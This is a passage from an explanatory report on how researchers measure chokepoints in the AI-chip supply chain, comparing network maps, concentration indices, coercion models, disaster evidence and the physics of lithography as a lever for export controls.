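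For networks without loops, they turn this into a score called disruption centrality. Let *d*(*j*) be the fraction of its output that firm *j* loses when the chosen supplier stops completely, and let *S*(*j*, *k*) be the share of an input that *j* buys from firm *k*. Then

*d*(*j*) = max over required inputs [ Σ over suppliers *k* of that input *S*(*j*, *k*) × *d*(*k*) ]

The sum is over rival suppliers of the same input, and the maximum is over the inputs that the firm cannot do without. If A stops, N loses all its processors and none of its memory. The larger of 1 and 0 is 1, so N loses all its output. If one memory maker stops, N loses none of its processors and a third of its memory, so it loses a third of its output. The score is the value of the lost final goods as a share of the whole economy's output, which in the example is just the output of the clouds.

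| Firm | Betweenness | Betweenness with the lens maker | Share of final output lost if the firm stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip firm N | 15 | 18 | All |
| Foundry F | 4 | 8 | All |
| Scanner maker A | 0 | 5 | All |
| Each memory maker | 0 | 0 | One third |
| Each cloud | 0 | 0 | One third |
| Lens maker | – | 0 | All |

Adding the lens maker leaves A's score unchanged, because a supplier's score depends on what lies downstream. Missing rivals can still distort the scores. If the researcher overlooked a competitor of F, F would look indispensable when it was not. The poor agreement between the two semiconductor maps suggests that such gaps are common.

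The model also makes the damage arrive too early. It treats a scanner as if F used it up in production, like a chip or a chemical, so the loss is felt at once. Elliott and Jackson present the calculation as a short-run extreme and show that the loss can be far smaller once firms have had time to adjust.

They adapt the method for deliberate cut-offs, in which a government chooses whom to deprive. They measure one country's power over another as the percentage of output the target loses for each per cent the aggressor loses. This measure is much closer than any of the standard scores to what an export-control official has to weigh.

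*Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (2021) introduces the economic systemic risk index, which is the fraction of all output in a supply network that is lost when one firm shuts down. The index includes losses from both customers that lose an input and suppliers that lose a buyer. It also separates essential inputs from non-essential ones, because a simulation that treats every input as essential will overstate the losses. For example, a tyre maker has to stop without rubber but can carry on at a somewhat lower level without its consultants.

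Network measures still require someone to decide which inputs are essential. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (2025) relies on a survey about which industries provide inputs that others cannot easily replace at short notice. The paper assigns each firm a single product based on a broad industry code. Memory makers and foundries both fall under electronic components, so the model would treat a memory maker as a possible replacement for TSMC. Using the index for AI chips would require much finer categories.

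### Product maps made with language models

Drawing up finer categories by hand is slow, and economists have begun to use language models for it. In *AI-Generated Production Networks*, Fetzer, Lambert and colleagues (2024) built a map called AIPNET whose nodes are the products in the international customs classification. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to list up to 20 goods connected to the production of each product, and repeated the question several times because the answers varied.

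The model often invented customs codes, so the researchers had it describe the goods in words and matched the descriptions to the official list by similarity of meaning. They then had the model recheck every proposed pair and removed the ones it rejected. The finished map has 5,633 products and 980,018 links.

In a test against official American and Mexican tables of what industries buy from each other, the AIPNET map was related to the tables, but not closely. An industry pair that scored one standard deviation higher on AIPNET was about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the American table of direct requirements. The comparison required merging thousands of products into a few hundred industries, which loses some of the detail that makes the map useful.

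A separate source, *Deciphering the global production network from cross-border firm transactions* (2025), offers some support. It inferred a product network from a billion real transactions and found that the network's structure resembled AIPNET's. It also found strong links between the products in a hand-mapped semiconductor supply chain.

Fetzer and colleagues rank the products with a variant of PageRank:

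*X* = (1 − *d*)*B* + *dAWX*

*X* is the list of scores and *A* is the map. *B* is a base score that combines how concentrated the trade in a product is with its share of world trade, and *W* weights the links by trade share. A product can therefore score high because many important products use it, even if little of it is traded internationally. In *One network, to rule them all*, a post on his website, Fetzer reports that gallium, for example, makes up a tiny part of world trade but scores near the top, not far below crude oil.

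AIPNET covers almost every traded good, so it is less likely than the older maps to leave out an important supplier. But customs categories are still too coarse to separate high-bandwidth memory from other memory chips, and there is no category for software. A link between two products also doesn't show that one is required to make the other, because in the checking stage the model judged only whether the first could realistically be an input for the second. Fetzer describes gallium as extremely hard to replace and says he and his colleagues are still working on a better way to measure how replaceable an input is.

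## Which chokepoints have network studies found?

Several teams have applied these scores to chips and AI since 2024, and their rankings differ. TSMC ranks first in one study and Google in another. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, ranks eighth in the first study and outside the top 15 in the second. Most of the difference arises because the teams mapped different things.

### Maps of countries

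The United States accounts for only 13% of world trade in finished chips, yet in 2020 it got foundries in Taiwan and South Korea to stop supplying Huawei. To explain how, *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Beaumier and Cartwright, 2024) splits the industry into four networks of countries, one each for design, materials, production equipment and assembled chips.

The last three networks use customs records for 2019. Those records capture little design work, so the design network uses citations among semiconductor patents from 1956 to 2019. It includes only inventions filed in all of Europe, the United States and Japan, because few companies pay for three filings on a weak idea. The measure is strength, calculated separately for each direction. High exports suggest control over a product, and high imports suggest dependence on other countries.

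| Network | Leading countries | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Design patents | US | Japan, in second place, has little more than a third as many citations |
| Silicon | China | China is also by far the largest importer |
| Hydrogen fluoride | China | Japan gets 99% of its imports from China |
| Production equipment | Japan, US, Netherlands | Together they supply 74% of Taiwan's imports and 52% of China's |
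| Assembled chips | Taiwan, South Korea | China imports more than the next five importers combined |

Trade data make China's position in silicon look stronger than it is, because most of its exports are low-grade material that must be purified before chipmakers can use it. South Korea and Germany supply 69% of the pure silicon that China imports. Hydrogen fluoride, a chemical for cleaning and etching wafers, has one customs code for all grades. China dominates trade under that code, although Japan led in the highly purified grade that chip plants need.

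The equipment map has the same weakness and does not show ASML's monopoly. The closest hint is that the Netherlands supplies 28% of Taiwan's equipment imports but only 7% of China's, which is consistent with Taiwan's lead in advanced chips. One of the customs codes in the total also covers doped silicon wafers, which are a material rather than equipment.

Beaumier and Cartwright argue that the United States is marginal in every network except design, and that it used its position there to control the trade in assembled chips. They call this "cross-network weaponization," in which a country that controls a hub in one network uses it to put pressure on whoever controls a hub in another.

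The idea fits the Huawei case well, but the patent counts support it only loosely. A foundry that defied Washington would have lost tools, software and support, but nobody can stop a foundry from citing a patent. Beaumier and Cartwright accept that patents give a partial view, and they add market data, including a 2021 estimate that American firms hold over 95% of the market for design software. They count Mentor Graphics as American, although Siemens of Germany bought it in 2017. "Marginal" also seems too weak a word for the position of the United States in equipment, since it is one of the three leading exporters.

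In NSPDI's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025), University of Virginia researchers simulated removing the best-connected countries from the trade networks for various microelectronics materials. For many key materials, removing the top 10% of trading countries broke up the whole network.

If 100 countries trade a material, the top 10% are ten countries, and no government could remove ten from the network at once. Even if the network broke, buyers who lost one supplier might find another. The result is better evidence that trade in these materials runs through a few hubs than that any one hub is a chokepoint.

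### A map of listed chip firms

*Strategic bottlenecks in the semiconductor industry supply chain* (Graham, Dani and Gregoriou, 2026) maps companies rather than countries. Maps of countries cannot rank individual firms such as ASML or TSMC. The paper starts from two Bloomberg share indices of large chip firms and takes the links from Bloomberg's supply-chain database, which estimates how much of a company's revenue or costs depends on each partner. The map has 122 firms and 140 links.

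They ranked the firms by betweenness and looked for the point where the scores drop off. One method put the cut after 15 firms. A second, which searches for the sharpest step down in the average, put it after eight, and they settled on those eight:

| Rank | Firm | Betweenness | Links | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSMC | 4,850 | 39 | Strategic |
| 2 | Mentor Graphics (Siemens EDA) | 2,848 | 24 | Bottleneck |
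| 3 | Cadence | 2,441 | 25 | Non-critical |
| 4 | Synopsys | 2,378 | 24 | Non-critical |
| 5 | Tokyo Electron | 2,239 | 26 | Leverage |
| 6 | Lam Research | 1,913 | 22 | Bottleneck |
| 7 | Nvidia | 1,756 | 4 | Leverage |
| 8 | ASML | 1,201 | 15 | Strategic |

SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, is tenth with 768. Samsung and Micron are not in the top 15.

All three makers of design software rank above ASML, probably because they have more customers on the map. Joining 122 firms takes at least 121 links, so a map with 140 has few alternative routes. A firm therefore lies on the path between each customer that has no other link and every other firm. If 23 of Mentor's 24 partners had no other link, Mentor would lie between each of those 23 and 98 other firms, and between every pair of the 23, for a score of 23 × 98 + 253 = 2,507. Its actual score is not much higher.

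The calculation also seems to ignore the direction of sales. If paths could only follow goods downstream, a firm could score at most 3,660 (60 firms upstream × 61 downstream) unless the network had many loops, but TSMC scores 4,850. Mentor's score therefore apparently counts paths between chip designers that license its software, although nothing passes between them.

Nvidia has only four links, apparently to TSMC and the three software vendors, so the cloud companies that buy its chips are missing. The link counts are also hard to reconcile with the size of the map. The counts for the eight firms add up to 179. At most 28 links can run between two of the eight and be counted twice, so the map would need at least 151 separate links.

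Graham and colleagues' ranking correlates strongly with PageRank (0.84) but not with eigenvector centrality (0.00), perhaps because eigenvector scores break down when all links run one way. These comparisons use the same 122 firms as the ranking, so they cannot reveal a supplier that the map leaves out. The researchers acknowledge that the database covers mainly large listed companies and that the map does not explicitly include suppliers further up the chain.

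The last column of the table adapts the Kraljic matrix, a 1983 tool for purchasing managers that sorts what a company buys by its effect on profit and the risk of losing supply. Graham and colleagues apply it from the supplier's side, sorting relationships by how much the customer depends on the supplier and how much profit the supplier makes. A relationship is "strategic" if both are high, "non-critical" if both are low, "bottleneck" if dependence is high and profit is low, and "leverage" if dependence is low and profit is high.

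Profit is the wrong criterion for a government choosing governance levers. Sorting by profit makes Mentor a bottleneck and Cadence and Synopsys non-critical, even though all three sell the same kind of software and the case studies describe high switching costs for each. The supporting figures are also thin, because each software vendor's classification rests on one customer, Nvidia, which pays Mentor about $50 million and Synopsys about $335 million.

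Graham and colleagues name TSMC and ASML as the most critical of the eight, although ASML has the lowest betweenness score. They evidently gave more weight to their knowledge of lithography than to the network analysis. A British government official on the panel they consulted agreed, calling shortages of EUV tools "the single biggest chokepoint".

### A map of AI news

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* covers far more organisations. Its researchers had a language model read more than 13,000 public documents, dated from November 2022 to October 2026, and record every relationship it found. After cleaning, the map has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The researchers checked 50 of these relationships by hand. Forty-five were right in every field, four had sources they could no longer check, and one had the wrong status. So the links on the map are mostly real, but we can learn little from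 this check about which links are missing.

Google has the most links (1,345), followed by Nvidia (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981) and Anthropic (771). Google also leads on betweenness, a measure of how often an organisation lies on the shortest paths between others. Nvidia reaches the most organisations within two steps downstream. No foundry, memory maker or toolmaker is in the top 15.

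This is partly because the search started from model developers. The links also depend on press coverage. The researchers count a relationship once for each month in which it appears, so Microsoft and OpenAI, which were in the news together in all 48 months, have a very strong tie, while a chipmaker that has bought the same gas from the same supplier for 20 years may have no recorded tie to it. ASML does appear on the map, for example as lead investor in the French AI company Mistral.

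TSMC ranks first, with a score of 1.60, only when the researchers limit the network to supply links between organisations and rank the organisations by SpringRank. The next five are Groq, Crusoe, GMI Cloud, IREN and Broadcom, most of which rent out computing power or run data centers. ASML supplies TSMC, so it should rank even higher. It may be missing because the ranking includes only organisations with at least 50 recorded links, and scanner sales rarely appear in AI news.

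The researchers also looked for chokepoints by having an algorithm sort the organisations into communities that deal mostly with each other, then counting each organisation's links to other communities. In computing hardware, Nvidia has 165 such links and AMD has 48. TSMC is eighth with 27, also behind Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Intel and OpenAI. An organisation with many links across communities may still be easy to replace, and TSMC is surely harder to replace in chipmaking than OpenAI, which ranks above it.

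### Concentration layer by layer

Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure how concentrated each layer is, without analyzing the network. American antitrust agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | Firm |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | Firm |
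| Design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | Firm |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | Firm |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 | Country |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | Firm |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | Country |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 | Country |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | Country |
| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | Firm |

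Several other steps in the supply chain have reported shares but no concentration index. One firm supplies 86% of AI accelerators, and Taiwan makes 92% of leading-edge processors. Five firms hold 70% of the market for chipmaking equipment, and five hold 90% of the market for silicon wafers. The 86% share alone implies an index of at least about 7,400 for accelerators.

Akimitsu concludes that concentration is low near the finished model and rises steeply towards chips and minerals. The table shows this pattern, but its unit of measurement changes from firms to countries partway up the chain, which matters a great deal for export controls. The figures for high-bandwidth memory fit shares of 57%, 22% and 21%. Two of the three makers are South Korean, so if SK Hynix holds the largest share, the index is about 6,600 by country instead of 4,174 by firm.

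The change is even larger for design software. Beaumier and Cartwright use an estimate that American firms hold 95% of the market. At that share, the index by country is above 9,000, and one of the least concentrated layers becomes one of the most concentrated. A customer refused by Synopsys might turn to Cadence, but a US government ban on sales to that customer would cut off both suppliers.

The figures also differ in age and quality. Akimitsu dates them all to July 2026, but the entries for EUV machines and leading-edge processors cite a 2021 study by CSET, and the EUV entry also cites a 2022 book. The older sources don't matter for EUV, since ASML is still the only supplier. Taiwan's 92% share may be out of date, however, because TSMC has started making advanced chips in Arizona. Beaumier and Cartwright took their figure for design software from the same CSET study, so agreement between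 the two papers is not always independent confirmation.

The mineral processing shares are from 2024. The figure for AI models covers one day, 20 July 2026, on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. It leaves out the use of chatbots through their own apps, so Akimitsu labels it a proxy.

Readers can examine the supply links behind such figures with the Supply Chain Explorer, an online tool from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory. It is organised by product, so they can start from an input and see who supplies it. That is closer to what a licensing officer needs to know than a ranking of companies by their number of links.

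### Four suppliers compared

ASML, TSMC, Nvidia and the memory makers are all hard to do without, and they land in very different places:

| Map and measure | ASML | TSMC | Nvidia | Memory makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, strength | Netherlands: among the top three equipment exporters | Taiwan: among the top two chip exporters | US: first in design patents | South Korea: among the top two chip exporters |
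| Listed chip firms, betweenness | 8th | 1st | 7th | SK Hynix 10th, others outside the top 15 |
| AI news, number of links | Outside the top 15 | Outside the top 15 | 2nd | Outside the top 15 |
| AI news, SpringRank | Outside the top six | 1st | Outside the top six | Outside the top six |
| Market shares, HHI | About 10,000 | 8,100 (packaging) | At least 7,400 | 4,174 |

ASML's rank as a chokepoint depends almost entirely on the measure used. Any score that rises with a firm's number of partners will rank ASML low, because it sells to only a handful of chipmakers. The HHI ranks it high because the index is based on a firm's rivals, not its customers, and ASML has no rivals.

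TSMC ranks high on most of the maps because it has many customers and few rivals. It ranks low on the number of links in AI news, probably because reporters write more often about the companies that sell chips and models than about the company that manufactures the chips.

Nvidia's rank depends more on the network studied than on the measure used to rank it. It has four links in a network of chip firms and over a thousand in a network of AI news, because only the second includes its customers.

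Memory makers rank low or in the middle nearly everywhere. Network scores that ignore substitutes are not enough to conclude that memory is a weak lever for governments. The HHI does count alternative suppliers, but it doesn't show whether they have spare capacity.

### Rankings and real cut-offs

Governments have cut off chip supplies several times, so researchers could check their rankings against what happened. In these studies, only Beaumier and Cartwright make a serious attempt to do so. In 2019 the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, which stopped it from buying American-made chips and cut its design arm, HiSilicon, off from American software and equipment. Huawei kept buying from foundries in Taiwan and South Korea, as one might expect given America's 13% share of the chip trade.

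The foundries stopped supplying Huawei only after the United States extended the foreign direct product rule in 2020. Huawei's chairman put the cost at up to $30 billion a year, and the company fell from second place in world smartphone sales to outside the top five. Beaumier and Cartwright also discuss Japan's 2019 controls on chemical exports to South Korea, which failed even though Japan seemed to dominate the supply.

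These cases fit the theory, but they are a weak test of it because the researchers already knew how each one had ended when they mapped the networks. The two Huawei episodes also came only a year apart. The law changed in that time, but America's place in the networks can hardly have changed much, so the comparison is better evidence about the foreign direct product rule than about strength scores.

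A better test would fix the ranking first, using data from before a cut-off, and then compare the predicted losses with the actual ones. It would need to include low-ranked suppliers, because otherwise it could not detect chokepoints that the ranking missed. Akimitsu notes that gallium prices outside China rose sharply after China restricted exports, but offers this as an illustration rather than a test. Graham and colleagues asked industry experts for their views, and the hand check in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* tested the links, not the rankings.

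## How much does losing an input hurt, and when can it be replaced?

Market shares and network positions help show which supplier could cut off a buyer, but how much the buyer would lose depends on how much it spends on the input, how well other inputs can replace it, and how long the buyer has to adjust.

### Cheap but essential inputs

When the price of an input rises, the cost of the finished product rises in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Akimitsu writes this as

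∂ ln *C* / ∂ ln *p* = *θ*

Here *C* is the cost of making one unit of the product, *p* is the price of the input and *θ* is the input's share of *C*. A 1% rise in *p* raises *C* by *θ* per cent. If memory makes up 40% of the cost of making an accelerator, a 10% rise in the price of memory raises that cost by 4%. If gallium makes up a thousandth of the cost of making a chip, even a tenfold rise in its price raises that cost by only about 0.9%.

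Akimitsu concludes that cheap minerals threaten chipmakers only when the minerals are unavailable. A chipmaker can easily pay ten times the usual price for gallium, but it cannot make the chip without gallium. A country that only trims its exports of a cheap input therefore does chipmakers little harm, because they can outbid other buyers for what is left and pay smugglers very well. To hurt them, the country has to stop nearly all of the supply.

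### The elasticity of substitution

Most suppliers are imperfect substitutes for one another, and the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily a buyer can switch between them. If one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to the others, the buyer's purchases from it fall by about *σ*% relative to its purchases from the others. A high *σ* means the buyer hardly cares whose version it gets.

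In the standard model, a buyer purchases an input from several suppliers whose versions differ somewhat. Its price index *P* is the least it must spend to get one unit's worth of the mix:

*P* = [Σ *a*(*k*) *p*(*k*)^(1−*σ*)]^(1/(1−*σ*))

Supplier *k* charges *p*(*k*), and *a*(*k*) measures how well its version suits the buyer. Each supplier's share of the buyer's spending equals its share of the sum in the brackets. If a coalition with a combined share *ω* withdraws, the sum shrinks to 1 − *ω* of its old size, so the price index rises by the factor

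*F* = (1 − *ω*)^(−1/(*σ*−1)), for *σ* above 1

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, use this factor to measure how much power a country gets from the goods it sells. They set *σ* at 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, which are harder to replace. The middle column is for an input between the two:

| Share of supply withdrawn | *F* if *σ* = 1.78 | *F* if *σ* = 3 | *F* if *σ* = 6 |
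|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 19 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 99% | about 370 | 10 | 2.5 |

A factor of 3.2 means that the buyer must spend 3.2 times as much to get the same benefit, even if the remaining suppliers do not change their prices. As *σ* falls towards 1, the factor grows without limit. When *σ* is 1 or less, the buyer needs every version to make its product, so any supplier can stop production, however small its market share.

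The last few per cent of control matter most. Suppose a coalition controls 99% of an input with a *σ* of 3, and a member with 9% of the supply drops out. The factor by which a cutoff would raise the buyer's price index falls from 10 to 3.2. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, counting the coalition as one seller, falls only from about 9,800 to 8,100. The departing member gains little power, since withdrawing its 9% would raise the price index by only 5%. Clayton and colleagues point out that the coalition's sharp loss of power supports the "China + 1" rule, by which Western managers keep at least one supplier outside China.

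One ally that stays out of a control can therefore undo it, but only if that ally can supply enough to replace what China loses. The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers will sell any amount at the old price, which is reasonable for a small country buying an ordinary good. But China is a very large buyer of chips, and a memory maker with a tenth of the market and no spare capacity could not meet Chinese demand until it had built more factories. The assumption is nearly true for design software, because a vendor outside the coalition could copy its program for any number of customers.

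### A theory of economic coercion

Clayton and colleagues call a country that can make such threats a hegemon, and they model coercion in this order:

1. Governments set their policies in advance. They may subsidise a domestic alternative to the hegemon's input or restrict purchases of it.
2. The hegemon demands something, such as money, limits on trade with a rival or a political concession, and threatens to withhold its inputs.
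3. Each target compares the cost of complying with the cost of losing the inputs, and complies if complying is no more expensive.

The hegemon's power over a target is therefore the gap between the target's profit with the inputs and its profit without them. The paper's simplified formula and chosen values imply that a buyer that imports all of its supply of one input keeps a fraction *F*^(−4*θ*) of its profit after a cut-off. If the input makes up 10% of spending and *σ* is 3, the buyer loses 37% of its profit when 90% of the supply disappears and 60% when 99% does. If the input makes up only 1% of spending, the losses are about 5% and 9%.

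These smaller losses would be misleading for gallium. The simplified formula assumes that a buyer can make up for a missing input by using more of its other inputs, but a chipmaker cannot replace gallium with extra silicon. The full formula has a separate elasticity for this kind of substitution, and the loss grows as that elasticity falls.

The theory also predicts how each side will behave before any threat is made. A hegemon has a reason to keep alternatives weak, for example by selling its own input cheaply or pressing customers to use less of their domestic version. Its customers have a reason to build alternatives even when these are worse and more expensive. In the simplest version of the model, every customer cuts itself off completely, and all end up poorer than they would have been without coercion. The hegemon can do better by committing to use less coercion, because more customers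 then stay dependent on it. The same argument applies to export controls, which give the target a reason to replace the supplier.

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2023), on which this theory builds, explains how a hegemon gains power by coordinating its threats across separate economic relationships. The foreign direct product rule works this way because it threatens a foundry with the loss of several suppliers at once.

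A third paper by the same economists, *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), compares threatening companies with threatening their government. Its opening example is ASML. The United States could press the company to stop selling advanced machines to China, or press the Dutch government to forbid the sales. Threatening companies works well when many small ones face the same choice, because each ignores how giving in weakens the others' alternatives. A government takes that effect into account, so it is harder to coerce. But a government can be threatened with harm to its whole economy, and it can give orders to companies that the threatening country could hardly hurt directly. ASML is a single firm with no rivals, so the advantage of threatening many small companies hardly applies, which may be one reason Washington has dealt with The Hague.

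Using trade data for 2019, Clayton and colleagues estimate that finance is an important source of American power and that almost all of China's power comes from manufacturing. Countries aligned with the United States, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the euro area, together often control more than 80 or 90% of the financial services another country imports. If their share fell from 90% to 80%, they would lose an enormous amount of power, because the factor calculated by the table's method drops from 19 to about 8 at a *σ* of 1.78.

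These estimates cannot rank the chokepoints in the chip industry because the main calculation puts all goods and non-financial services into one group, which hides ASML's monopoly. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping may also hide Chinese control of minerals such as rare earths. They also consider only the medium run, after firms have had time to rearrange their purchases, and leave the time needed to build new capacity to later research.

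### Storms and an earthquake

Natural disasters help measure the short-run effect of losing an input, since they stop some suppliers and spare others for reasons unrelated to business. *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) studies 41 American disasters between 1978 and 2013 that each caused more than $1 billion in damage. Listed American companies must name any customer that accounts for over 10% of their sales, which shows who bought from whom. The study follows 2,051 customers and leaves out any within 300 miles of the supplier, because the same disaster might have hit both.

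When a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, from an average of about 10%. This drop was far larger than the suppliers' share of their customers' costs, about 2.5%, would suggest. For each dollar of sales the suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40 in sales. The customers' sales did not later rise above normal, so these sales were lost rather than postponed. The customers' share prices also fell by about 1%.

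The damage depended on how hard the supplier was to replace. Customers' growth fell by 4 to 5 points when the supplier made differentiated goods, but by only about 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, when it made standard goods. When Barrot and Sauvagnat instead classified suppliers by research spending or patents, the gap was narrower, with falls of 3 to 4 points for customers of hard-to-replace suppliers and 1 to 2 points for the rest.

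The suppliers' sales growth dropped in the quarter after the disaster, but their customers' drop became clear only about two quarters later. Stocks of parts probably explain some of this delay.

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced the effects of a single disaster much further through the supply network. The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 devastated four prefectures that produced only 4.6% of Japan's output. Using a credit agency's records on about half of all Japanese firms, they compared firms by how many supply links separated them from the disaster area.

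| Position in the network | Change in sales growth in the following year (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Customers of firms in the disaster area | −3.8 |
| Suppliers of those firms | −3.1 |
| Customers' customers | −2.8 |
| Suppliers' suppliers | −2.1 |

Power cuts are unlikely to explain the pattern, because firms in western Japan, which runs on a different electrical frequency from the east and kept its supply, had similar losses. The effect also disappeared when the researchers shuffled the supply links at random. Using a model of the whole economy, they estimate that the disaster lowered Japan's growth that year by 0.47 percentage points, compared with 0.21 if there had been no supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country.

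Both studies are good evidence that losing a small supplier can do a lot of damage within a year, but they are weaker evidence about export controls. Storms come with little warning, and the supplier usually recovers. A government may announce an export control in advance and keep it for years, so buyers can stock up beforehand but cannot simply wait for the supplier to return.

### How *σ* changes with time

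Buyers can replace an input more easily as time passes, as the estimates of *σ* that Carvalho and colleagues compare show. Within a few months of the earthquake, American subsidiaries of Japanese companies had a *σ* between 0.20 and 0.62 across their inputs. Carvalho and colleagues estimate a *σ* of 1.18 for Japanese firms over one year. A study of Indian factories over seven years found values from 4.7 to 8.

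In the formula, losing half the supply stops production if *σ* is below 1. It raises the price index more than fortyfold if *σ* is 1.18, but by only about 20% if *σ* is 4.7. The three estimates come from different countries and use different categories of inputs, so the exact figures mean little. An average over thousands of ordinary inputs is also a poor guide to a specialised machine, whose *σ* may stay below 1 for much longer.

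Buyers often adjust by using less of an input instead of switching to another. Akimitsu reports that manufacturers use nearly 30% less rare-earth material per unit than in 2010. By contrast, copper users have not switched to aluminium, although the ratio of copper's price to aluminium's has been above 3.5 for most of the past five years and many people expected a switch once it passed 3.

### Stockpiles

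A stockpile buys time. If a buyer holds *S* units, uses *u* a month and can still obtain *m* a month from elsewhere, the stock lasts

*T* = *S* / (*u* − *m*) months

A year's supply lasts 12 months if nothing else arrives, about 17 months if the buyer cuts its use by 30%, and 24 months if other sources still cover half of its needs. For a government, the important figure is the gap between *T*, the time the stock lasts, and the time the buyer needs to find or build a replacement. If the replacement takes three years and the stock lasts one, the control hurts for two years. If the stock lasts three years, the control may never hurt, although the buyer has had to pay for the stock. A long public debate about a control can therefore weaken it by giving the buyer time to stockpile before it takes effect.

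Some inputs are much easier to store than others. Gallium keeps for years, while many photoresists spoil within months. A lithography machine lasts for years if its owner can maintain it, so a chipmaker can keep using the machines it has after losing access to new ones. Memory and finished chips can also be stockpiled, but they become outdated as competitors buy newer generations.

For minerals, Akimitsu recommends stockpiles and substitution where the ore is scarce, and new processing plants where the ore is plentiful but processing is concentrated.

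### Know-how and the time to replace

Money can speed up construction more easily than learning, because much of the knowledge at a chip factory or toolmaker is tacit, meaning that staff learned it by doing the work and could not fully write it down. Engineers with complete drawings for a machine would still have to find out how to align it, keep it running and trace its faults. The quickest way to acquire such knowledge is to hire people who already have it, which is why some export controls cover engineers' services as well as machines.

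One common way to estimate how long it would take to replace an input is to look at how long similar projects took. Akimitsu reports that a new mine usually takes at least ten years to go from discovery of the ore to production, including four or five years of construction. He expects a new refinery to take even longer, partly because investors fear that the dominant producer will cut its prices until the refinery fails. Gallium could be quicker to replace, since an existing alumina plant needs only extra equipment to recover it.

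Replacing an input may be easier or harder than past projects suggest. A newcomer knows that the technology works and may have government funding, which the pioneer often lacked. But a company under export controls cannot buy the best parts in the world, as the pioneer could.

The other way is to list the steps and add up those that must happen in sequence. Suppose a new supplier needs 18 months to develop a machine, 24 months to build a plant and 12 months to pass its customers' tests. If it develops the machine while it builds the plant, the total is 36 months rather than 54. The testing time is the hardest to predict, because tacit knowledge matters most there and each failure can send the engineers back to an earlier step.

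Estimates of when the same technology can be replaced also differ because analysts define replacement differently. A company may show a working prototype years before it can make thousands of units that customers trust, and a sanctioned buyer may settle for a worse product much sooner than a buyer with a choice.

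## How strong a lever is lithography?

Lithography machines would probably take China longer to replace than any other input to an AI chip. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, has never shipped one to China. Immersion DUV machines are a weaker lever, because China already owns several hundred of them and its chipmakers have learned to make fairly advanced chips with them. The US and Dutch governments are now arguing about whether ASML may sell China more of these machines and keep servicing the ones it has sold.

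### How a scanner prints a pattern

A lithography scanner works like a slide projector that shrinks the picture instead of enlarging it. Light shines through a mask, a glass plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and lenses project the image onto the photoresist at a quarter of its size. The machine exposes an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, then moves the wafer to expose the next one. It also has to align each layer with the previous one, and in the best machines the remaining error, called overlay, is under two nanometres.

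Fine patterns are hard to print because light spreads out when it passes through narrow gaps. The closer together the lines on the mask are, the wider the light spreads, and light that spreads too far misses the lens. The finest pattern a scanner can print in one exposure is

half-pitch = *k*1 × *λ* / NA

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so the half-pitch is roughly the width of a line. *λ* is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can take in. *k*1 depends on everything else, such as the angle of the illumination and the quality of the photoresist.

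*k*1 cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Lines with a pitch *p* split the light into separate beams, and the angles of neighboring beams differ by *λ*/*p*, measured on the same scale as NA. The lens needs at least two beams to form an image, and it accepts only angles between −NA and +NA, so *λ*/*p* can be at most 2NA. The half-pitch, *p*/2, is therefore at least 0.25 × *λ*/NA.

| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | NA | *k*1 | Half-pitch (nm) |
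|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 56 |
| Immersion DUV | 193 | 1.35 | 0.27 | 39 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 13 |
| Newest EUV ("High-NA") | 13.5 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 8 |

Immersion machines keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Water bends light more than air does, which raises the aperture above 1, the limit in air. This approach has little room left to improve. Even with *k*1 at its minimum, an immersion machine could print a half-pitch no smaller than 36 nanometres, so printing finer lines in one exposure requires light with a shorter wavelength.

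### Making fine patterns without EUV

A chipmaker without EUV can make one layer in several rounds, a technique called multiple patterning. In the simplest version, the chipmaker prints and etches every second line, then the lines in between. In another version, it prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. The film on both sides stays, so each printed line leaves two lines, or four if the process is repeated.

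An immersion machine can print lines as close as 78 nanometres apart in one exposure. Doubling the lines reduces this spacing, or pitch, to 39 nanometres, and quadrupling them reduces it to about 20. The tightest wiring on a 5-nanometre-class chip has a pitch of about 30 nanometres, so a plant with only immersion machines has to quadruple the lines, while an EUV machine can print them in one exposure.

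Each round of patterning needs its own coating, etching and cleaning, and extra masks are needed to cut the lines to length. ASML has estimated that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 critical exposures with immersion machines alone and nine with EUV. Every extra step can damage chips. If each step spoiled 0.5% of them, 40 extra steps would spoil about 18%. The rounds must also line up with one another, so overlay errors do more harm.

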